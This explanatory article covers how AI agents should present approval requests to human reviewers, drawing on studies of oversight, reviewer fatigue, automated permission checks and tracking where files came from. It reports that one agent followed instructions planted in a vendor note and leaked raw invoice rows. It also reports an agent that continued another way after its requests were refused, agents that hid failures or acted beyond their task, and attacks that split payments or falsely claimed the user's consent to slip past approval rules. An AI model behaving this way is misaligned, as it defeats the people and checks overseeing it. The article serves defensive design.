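# How AI agents should present evidence to the people who approve their actions

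## What an approval request is and what a good one achieves

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in steps, such as searching an inbox, running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some of these steps reach people outside the organization or are hard to undo, so developers commonly make the agent stop before them and wait for a person's permission. An approval request is what the person sees when the agent stops. The reviewer is the person who answers the request, and is often the user who set the task.

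Approval requests are one of several forms of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it run and check the result afterwards. Approval requests are common in commercial products. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and four of them asked the user for permission at least some of the time.

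### The pause and the possible answers

To send an email, a language model writes a tool call, which names a tool (say, "send email") and gives the arguments (recipient, text, attachment). Ordinary software then executes the call, and a person can step in before it does. According to the *human in the loop* documentation for LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, the software compares each call with a policy the developer wrote. If the policy requires review, the software saves the agent's state and halts until an answer arrives. The request carries the tool's name, its arguments and a description, which by default opens with the words "Tool execution requires approval". Unless the developer adds more, the reviewer sees the agent's next step but none of the steps that led to it.

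The reviewer can usually do more than approve or deny. LangChain's toolkit lets a person approve the call, edit its arguments or reject it with feedback. Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude agents adds "approve and remember", which creates a rule so that matching calls skip the prompt next time, and an option to replace the task with a new instruction. Neither list has a separate option for requesting more information, so a reviewer who wants it has to reject the call and put the question in the rejection message, which the agent reads before it tries again.

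These answers can have side effects. LangChain warns that a heavy edit can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times. A denial blocks one call but may leave the agent's goal unchanged. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a software practitioner who refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was respecting the refusals.

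### A file for the auditor

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from routine accounting work. A user gives an agent some supplier invoices to reconcile and tells it to share the results with the company's outside auditor, but as "summary totals only". The agent opens a note from a vendor in which someone has planted instructions. It follows them and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

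Every detail of that request is acceptable on its own. The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name raises no concern. The problem is in how the rows that went into the file relate to the limit the user set at the start. A reviewer who sees only "Send report.csv to the auditor?" can't detect it.

A fuller request for the same action would have these parts:

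- the exact action: this file, to this address, with this tool
- the user's own instruction, word for word: summary totals only
- a consequence statement, one sentence on what the action will bring about given the steps before it: the auditor will receive a file built from raw invoice rows
- the evidence for that sentence, with its sources: the logged steps in which the agent selected the rows and wrote the file
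- whatever remains uncertain, such as whether the auditor needs the rows for some other reason
- where the decision is a close one, the case for and against
- the answers the reviewer can give

The approval screen that Hossain and colleagues built shows the instruction, the action, the consequence and the logged steps, and it flags missing evidence. It gives no verdict, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

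### Why the reviewer depends on the request

Agents produce too much work for a reviewer to ignore the approval request and reconstruct what was done. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner study in which one developer reported that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. The material is also scattered. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a dense stream of reasoning text, tool choices, arguments and plans, spread over components that can change or disappear. The reviewer is often also the agent's user, and so has to deal with all this while trying to get their own work done.

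A short request can leave out most of what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it authorizes whatever the script does.

Many agents display a trace, a running record of their steps that may include reasoning, summaries and screenshots, and they write much of its text themselves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched a participant use a web-browsing agent to order food. The log showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. This was probably a mistake rather than deception, but Mitchell and colleagues also point to work in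 which agents concealed failures in their reports. Reviewers can check an agent's account against recorded evidence, meaning facts logged by software the agent does not control.

Of the 115 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Such doubt does not reliably lead people to check requests carefully. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and a fifth approved by default. Because these answers are self-reported, the share who read carefully is probably lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

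### Two rates

The purpose of a request is to help the reviewer deny bad actions and approve good ones. Hossain and colleagues measure this with two rates. The unsafe approval rate is how often the reviewer approves requests that should be denied, and the legitimate approval rate is how often the reviewer approves requests that should be approved. A good request format lowers the unsafe rate and keeps the legitimate rate high.

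Either number alone is easy to game. Suppose five reviewers each handle the same 100 requests, of which 20 are bad and 80 are good.

| Reviewer | Bad requests approved (of 20) | Unsafe approval rate | Good requests approved (of 80) | Legitimate approval rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| Denies everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 20 |
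| Tosses a coin | 10 | 50% | 40 | 50% | 50 |
| Denies whatever looks odd | 4 | 20% | 44 | 55% | 60 |
| Checks the evidence | 4 | 20% | 72 | 90% | 88 |

The last reviewer differs from the others in the gap between the legitimate approval rate and the unsafe approval rate. The gap is 70 points for the reviewer who checks the evidence, 35 for the one who denies whatever looks odd, and zero for the first three (signal detection theory supplies finer measures than this subtraction). Neither rate is enough on its own, because a reviewer can achieve a perfect unsafe approval rate by denying everything, which makes the agent useless, or a perfect legitimate approval rate by approving everything, which makes the review useless. Counting correct decisions doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who approves everything gets 80 of the 100 decisions right here and would get 99 right if only one request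 were bad.

An interface that reduces approvals of unsafe requests can also reduce approvals of legitimate ones. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious, with 20 people on each of four interfaces. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. Adding the exact arguments lowered those rates to 43.3% and 90.0%. With a full log in time order and the user's original instruction, the rates were 32.5% and 87.5%. With a consequence-based screen containing the same facts as the log, they were 24.2% and 85.8%. The gap between the two rates widened from about 37 points with the conventional prompt to about 62 with the consequence-based screen. The improvement from the log to the consequence-based screen is the least certain. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate fell by 7.9 points, with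 a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise.

The small loss of legitimate approvals matters more than it seems because bad requests are rare in ordinary use. If the consequence screen's rates held for 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad, the reviewer would approve two or three bad requests and reject about 140 good ones. The rates would surely shift, since people who almost never see a bad request tend to stop looking for one, but the example shows why a format that merely makes people nervous is a poor choice.

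Both rates presuppose that somebody knows which requests should be approved, which can be hard to know. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes what the task requires from what the user prefers. Booking the airport ride is part of the job if the user asked for one, but the same user may still want the agent to ask first. Technical permission is also a poor guide. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. The most workable standard is probably the decision the user would make if they knew all the relevant facts. That standard fits the auditor case, where the agent broke no access rule.

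### Trust and accuracy

A reviewer short of time looks for shortcuts, and one of the easiest is to judge a text by its fluency, meaning how smoothly and confidently it is written. Language models write fluently about nearly everything, so fluency is weak evidence that a particular statement is correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users nevertheless took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

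Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than it deserves. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. In an approval setting, overreliance raises the unsafe approval rate, and underreliance lowers the legitimate approval rate.

Measuring how much people trust the agent won't reveal either failure, because a change of interface can affect trust without affecting the accuracy of decisions, or the reverse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the trace of their web-browsing agent and tested it with 12 people, who found errors faster than before, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent had been right. A team that measured only users' confidence would have judged the redesign a success.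 The effect sizes are rough with so few participants, but the pattern is reason enough to measure decisions directly. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees distinguished trust from accuracy, trusting the tool but adding that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

Mitchell and colleagues worry that if developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train later systems on them, training will over the longer term favor whatever gets approved, including confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measured effect, but it gives developers a reason not to use the raw approval rate as a target.

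### Does adding a person help?

All this rests on the assumption that a person and an AI system together will do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, the combinations did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better in that experiment, the human alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

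In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, human-AI teams scored on average between the human alone and the AI alone. Writers often misreport this result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for instance, say the teams did worse than either alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone, the AI reached 73%, and the two together reached 69%. In another with the same design, which used photographs of birds, people reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Across the collection, teams outperformed both the human and the AI when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

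In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after input from an AI, which is roughly how an approval works. But the participants were mostly classifying reviews, images or cases rather than authorizing actions at the end of long chains of work, and the experiments predate today's agents.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data, with small spot checks by hand, yielding 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Explanations made no significant difference to performance in the earlier data, but in the newer data people gained more over working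 alone when the AI gave an explanation. They also gained more when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and this division of labor was also associated with better results relative to the stronger of the two. These are correlations across very different experiments, so they suggest designs to try but do not prove that the designs work.

The most useful idea for approval requests is to divide the work according to what the agent and the user each do best. In the auditor case, the agent can read a thousand invoice rows faster than any person, and a log can record where each row went. Only the user knows what "summary totals only" was meant to protect and whether the auditor has since asked for more. The request should therefore tell the user that the file contains raw rows, so that they can apply this knowledge without having to re-check the rows.

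## Choosing which decisions to put to a reviewer, and how often

Each approval request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a developer has to decide which steps need one before deciding how to word it. Much of the evidence on this comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, it stopped asking most subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent, to approve each step. The new default, auto mode, has a second model check the agent's tool calls and block those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

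### One dangerous command per session

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one (approving it ran nothing harmful). Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

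Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers added little because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the design made things hard for the humans. The testers weren't in their own codebases, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been wiped. The prompt showed only a command, without its effect or the steps that led to it, so the 13.6% figure applies to people working from a poor request. "Clearly dangerous" commands are also the easy case for software. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment, so we can't tell how often each approved legitimate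 actions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed to the 11% that auto mode missed and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found harm that the user had not clearly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading, but the difference is in the same direction.

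### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is little evidence of how carefully they review, because most requests are probably fine and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, so the higher rejection rate doesn't mean they review plans 13 times as carefully. A plan may be clumsy, miss a requirement or differ from how the user would do it, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for a revision. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent works. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach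 (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% rejection rate shows that people read plans closely enough to have opinions about them, but Anthropic's data don't show whether they would notice a dangerous step.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Among those in this survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the association remained after adjusting for use. These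 are self-reports from a non-representative sample, but they give little reason to expect that telling reviewers to be careful will help much.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and 43% of active command-line users had rules that in practice allowed almost any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 80 of its 290 reports of damage involved automatic approval, which some users had turned on to escape hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that a string of approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than preference. A tool that learns from those approvals what to allow in future could therefore allow actions the user doesn't want.

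### Habituation and rare targets

Researchers had documented habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt, well before there were AI agents. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time, and in which people saw a permission request without understanding it. In the 2000s most web users ignored browser warnings about a site's security certificate, and some people argued for dropping the warnings. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, recount that researchers instead simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic, and compliance improved dramatically. Agents can't copy all of this, because the right answer to "delete these branches?" depends on what a particular user meant, whereas a browser maker can pick one safe default for everybody.

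Habituation within a session can't explain most of Anthropic's result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Many probably had the habit before they started. Each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the early and late figures also come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have already been faster to click.

The rarity of bad requests is probably another cause. In studies of simulated baggage screening, psychologists have found that people miss a target more often when it is rare. Part of this is reasonable. Suppose 1 request in 200 is harmful, and some oddity is ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. A request with that oddity still has only about a 5% chance of being harmful, so a reviewer who ignores the oddity is right 19 times out of 20. If half of all requests were harmful, a request with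 the same oddity would have a 91% chance of being harmful.

The experiments fit this pattern. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were malicious, and people with a conventional prompt denied 45% of those. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day, and 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the task. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Anthropic's testers, who saw one bad prompt per session, caught 13.6%. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to rarity, but tests with many bad requests very likely overstate detection rates in ordinary use.

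### A thousand requests, five of them harmful

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports the missing false-alarm rate: auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Auto mode checks actions in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, then a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The filter caught 93.4% of the overeager actions but also flagged 8.5% of harmless calls.

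The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests, 5 of them harmful. For an ordinary prompt, it uses an assumed denial rate of 3% for harmless requests, in line with Claude Code's overall rejection rate. The bottom row uses the rates Hossain and colleagues measured for their consequence-based screen.

| Check | Harmful requests stopped (of 5) | Harmless requests blocked (of 995) | Requests a person reads |
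|---|---|---|---|
| Person reads every prompt | 0.7 | 30 | 1,000 |
| The same, after 50 or more prompts | 0.3 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Automated check, rate from the tester study | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Automated check, rate on overeager actions | 4.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Fast filter, then a person with an ordinary prompt | 0.6 | 3 | 89 |
| Fast filter, then a person with a consequence-based screen | 3.5 | 12 | 89 |

The rates come from different tests, people and software versions, so only the large differences are meaningful. The 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's, particularly because file edits bypassed the check.

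Pairing a good filter with an inattentive reviewer is the combination to worry about. It cuts the reading by 91% but stops fewer harmful requests than having that reviewer read everything, because the reviewer overrules most of the filter's correct alarms.

Something similar happened in the simulated-day study, where cutting the number of prompts didn't by itself make people better at answering them. In one condition, a model approved routine actions and escalated the rest, including all 7 overreach actions, and participants approved 46.1% of those 7. They had 10 prompts to answer instead of 18, and most of the 10 should have been denied, yet they blocked no more overreach than people who had to answer every prompt. Not all of the overreach was harmful. Most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport unasked, but far fewer let it post publicly that they were traveling.

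A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly suggests that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The simulation assumes a rate of fatigue rather than measuring one, so it supports this reasoning but not any particular number of prompts.

### Approving actions, batches, plans or results

A developer can have an agent ask a reviewer to approve a single action, a batch of related actions, a plan or a finished result, and the reviewer can catch different mistakes in each.

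When reviewers approve actions one at a time, they see the exact command just before it runs. Only then are all the details of the action settled, and payments and emails to outsiders need this kind of approval. But it also requires the most work from reviewers. Wang and colleagues note that a request such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of prompts.

In a batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it lets people evaluate related actions side by side. In the auditor case, showing the copying of the invoice rows together with the email would have made the problem much easier to see than showing the email alone. Batch review requires that the agent can do the work provisionally, as it can with edits to a local copy of code. Showing concrete changes may also hold people's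 attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the seven action types, including destructive commands, without checking them.

The planning stage is the right time to correct the agent's direction, because changing a plan takes almost no work. But approving a plan doesn't establish what the agent will later do, even though experienced developers in research cited by Mitchell and colleagues treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's actions. In the auditor case, a plan drawn up before the agent opened the vendor's note would have included "send summary totals", and the user would have been right to approve it. The instructions that changed the outcome arrived afterwards. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the steps described in it, and the agent should make a new request when it departs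 from the plan or reaches a step that can't be undone.

Reviewing the finished result works for output that is easy to discard, such as a draft, but it misses harm that doesn't show in the result. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose secrets, even when the resulting code looks perfect.

### Routing by harm and reversibility

A developer can also sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it, instead of choosing one of these options for a whole task. Auto mode sorts them into three tiers. Reading and searching files needs no check. Edits inside the project folder also need no check, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to the automated check. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session,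 the system brings in the user.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. For reversible actions, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests a short countdown, after which the agent continues unless the user has cancelled.

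Attackers can exploit gaps in the rules that decide which actions need review. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. Another attack succeeded because the agent claimed that the user had asked for a change to its memory, and the policy didn't require any check of that claim. Thresholds should therefore apply to running totals, and a system should never skip an approval request because of the agent's own explanation for its action.

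Letting users write the rules did poorly in its one direct test. A third group in the simulated-day study set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Most of the overreach that got through had the user's explicit approval. The study doesn't show why, but perhaps having set a rule felt like having dealt with the matter. Assignment to this group wasn't fully random, though the randomly assigned part of the sample gave a similar result. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

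Standing permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products and found that only two supported narrowing permissions later. A prompt that offers "always allow" should state what the permission covers and when it ends.

### A model of how often to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, study how often an agent should stop during a long task when no single step is especially dangerous. They treat this as a scheduling problem, in which the aim is to finish the task correctly in the least time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Participants tended to check whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, go back through the steps to find the first mistake, correct it, and wait while the agent redid the rest.

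The model gives each of these activities a time cost and each step a probability *p* of being done correctly. Once a step goes wrong, everything after it counts as wrong. If the user last verified step *i* and the next check comes at step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is, with equal values for every step:

$$T(i,j) = t_{confirm} + p^{\,j-i}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} p^{\,m-i-1}(1-p)\,\big[(m-i)\,t_{diagnose} + t_{correct} + (j-m+1)\,t_{redo} + V(m-1)\big]$$

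*V* is the expected remaining time from a verified step if all later checks are in the best places. The first term is the time the check takes. The second covers the case where every step since the last check was right. The sum covers each place *m* where the first mistake could be, and adds the time to find it, correct it and redo the work. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

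An agent that is 91% accurate at each step has only about a 32% chance of completing a 12-step task without an error, so waiting until the end to check usually means redoing something. For a simulated 16-step task, the recommended schedule under the model is a check after almost every step when accuracy is 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it is 99%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a check only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checkpoints. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. If an agent can stop for review only once or twice, it should probably do so early.

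The model counts only time, so it treats a wrong item in a shopping cart and a wrong recipient for a confidential file as equally serious if they take equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks on high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The model also assumes that a person who looks will see the mistake. The experiment's design made that nearly true, since six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. If a reviewer misses most errors, a checkpoint takes as much time but catches far fewer, and adding more checkpoints could make each one less effective. The accuracy figures also date from 2025, and under this model today's agents would need fewer checks.

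### People or automated checks?

Wang and colleagues make the fullest case for keeping people involved. They argue that users' instructions are vague and that the right decision depends partly on facts that appear nowhere in the text, such as who the user is and what they would mind, so a better model can't recover them. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a model that guards it. They also cite industry practice as of April 2026, when 15 of the 21 products they examined had approval prompts and none had a model that judged whether an action matched the user's intent.

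The argument from practice is weaker than it was. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Auto mode also partly addresses the worry about manipulation. Its check sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content of files and web pages, so neither the agent's arguments nor planted instructions can reach it directly. In a third-party test, none of 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models through planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on.

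The argument about missing information is much stronger. Anthropic found that in most cases where its check missed a dangerous action, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. The user could have quickly clarified this if asked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

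On this evidence, an automated check should do the routine screening and be able to block actions without a person's agreement. For some categories of action, a casual click shouldn't lift the block. Auto mode already requires a user who wants to send secrets outside the organization to leave the mode or run the command personally. People should make the decisions that depend on what they meant or what they are willing to risk, and the request should address exactly that. For example, a user can answer "Overwrite the shared history, including two commits by a colleague?" If the request shows only a command and an approve button, the user has to repeat the software's screening, which Anthropic's testers did far worse than the software.

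Some dangerous actions can get past both human and model reviewers. Willison describes a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The command looks ordinary, so a person or a model could easily approve it. In such cases, it is safer to keep sensitive data and powerful tools out of the agent's reach.

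## Stating the exact action and what it will cause

Even when an agent stops at the right step, the reviewer has to work out what that step will do. Sometimes the reviewer can see the problem in the request itself, as when an agent wants to pay a supplier the user has ruled out. Hossain and colleagues call this a local violation. In a cumulative violation, each part of the pending action is acceptable, but its connection to earlier steps creates a problem, as with the invoice file for the auditor. Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is designed to show that connection before the reviewer answers.

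### Four rules, applied to the invoice file

In the auditor case, the user had asked for "summary totals only", but the agent selected raw invoice rows and wrote them to report.csv before asking to send it.

The ledger's first rule is to quote the user's restriction word for word. The quotation appears at the top of the screen, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory or on the agent's paraphrase. A paraphrase such as "send the auditor the invoice summary" would omit the word "only" and therefore the restriction.

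Below the quotation, the screen shows the exact action: the tool, the file and the recipient. These details come from a recorder that captures the agent's calls, with their arguments and effects.

The third rule is to state the combined consequence. Directly above the decision buttons, the screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent.

Under the fourth rule, every claim links to the events behind it. The screen highlights the two logged steps, selecting the rows and writing the file, and the reviewer can open either one. Hossain and colleagues consider this rule essential because people tend to rely too much on a summary they can't check.

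Small differences in wording matter a good deal. Here are four ways to describe the same pending action:

| Wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Send report.csv to the auditor" | Where the contents came from |
| "Share the reconciliation results with the auditor" | The file itself, as well as where its contents came from |
| "Warning: this may go against your instructions" | Which instruction, and why |
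| "The auditor will receive a file into which the agent copied raw invoice rows" | Nothing the reviewer needs for a comparison with "summary totals only" |

The verb in the last version was chosen deliberately, because the ledger's description of the attachment as "built from raw invoice rows" would also be true of a correct file of totals, since the agent has to read the rows to add them up. A consequence statement should therefore include both where the data came from and what the agent did to it (copied it, summed it, removed the names).

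### A deleted database

Cumulative problems can arise without an attacker. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an accident involving Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site offering free data courses. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages.

Grigorev described the sequence in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was on a new laptop without the state file, so Terraform began duplicating things that already existed. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the real state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then suggested running "terraform destroy" instead of deleting items one by one.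 Grigorev thought this sensible and agreed. The command deletes everything listed in the state file, which by then described the live site.

The command "terraform destroy" would have been harmless an hour earlier. A useful request would have read something like "This will delete your production database and everything else in the state file from your old laptop". Terraform can provide part of this warning. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* describes a preview that lists each item a command would affect and ends with a count such as "0 to add, 0 to change, 4 to destroy". Terraform computes the list from the configuration and the recorded state, so it doesn't depend on the agent's understanding. But the list wouldn't have explained why production was on it, so the reviewer would also have needed the record of the agent unpacking the archive.

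Deleting the database also deleted its automatic backups. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, had not known this would happen, and a history of files and commands would not have revealed it either. (Amazon still had a copy and restored it about a day later.) A good consequence statement sometimes needs facts about a tool's side effects, which somebody has to write down in advance.

*From Control to Foresight (2026)* proposes a different kind of preview, in which the agent simulates several possible futures and shows them to the person before committing to one. This could help someone choose between travel plans, for example. It is weaker as a safety check because the simulation has the same blind spots as the agent. An agent that thought it was cleaning up duplicates would presumably have simulated a successful clean-up.

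### How software tracks where a file came from

To produce its consequence statements, the ledger keeps a graph of files and other resources. Each link records that one thing was derived from another, that the agent copied it somewhere, or that somebody gained access to it. When the agent writes a new file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits the origins of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \mathcal{L}(z_2) \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k)$$

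Here 𝓛(*z*) is the set of origins recorded for *z*. Suppose the agent reads the invoices and the vendor's note and then writes report.csv. The file now has both as origins. If the agent renames it or puts it in a zip archive, the origins carry over. The rule ensures that no sensitive origin is silently dropped, without assuming that the agent used every input.

Security researchers call this approach information-flow control. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which anything derived from both public and secret data counts as secret. The same logic applies to lists of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

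The drawback is that the marks spread. An agent that has read one confidential email may pass the mark on to everything it writes afterwards, including a lunch invitation. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks in which groups of agents passed data to each other and no mark could be removed. They measured the share of tool calls that involved sensitive marks. The avoidable part of that share grew as tasks lengthened from 4 to 20 calls. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread, but some remained even with the best possible arrangement. Every approval request in a long session could therefore carry the same warning about confidential data, and reviewers would soon stop reading it.

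Much of the excess comes from the language model itself. Software can track what went into a prompt, but not which parts the model used. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, examined places where open-source programs call a language model and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Their tool uses the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier parts of a text, to estimate which inputs mattered. When set to miss about 1% of the true links between inputs and outputs, it removed 44–66% of the false ones, depending on the model. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary marks.

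A 1% miss rate is small, but each miss drops a real origin from the record. An approval screen could avoid that loss by using the estimate to choose its wording. It could say "The agent copied these rows from the payroll file" or "The agent had also read the payroll file." Both are true statements about origins, but they give the reviewer very different reasons to worry.

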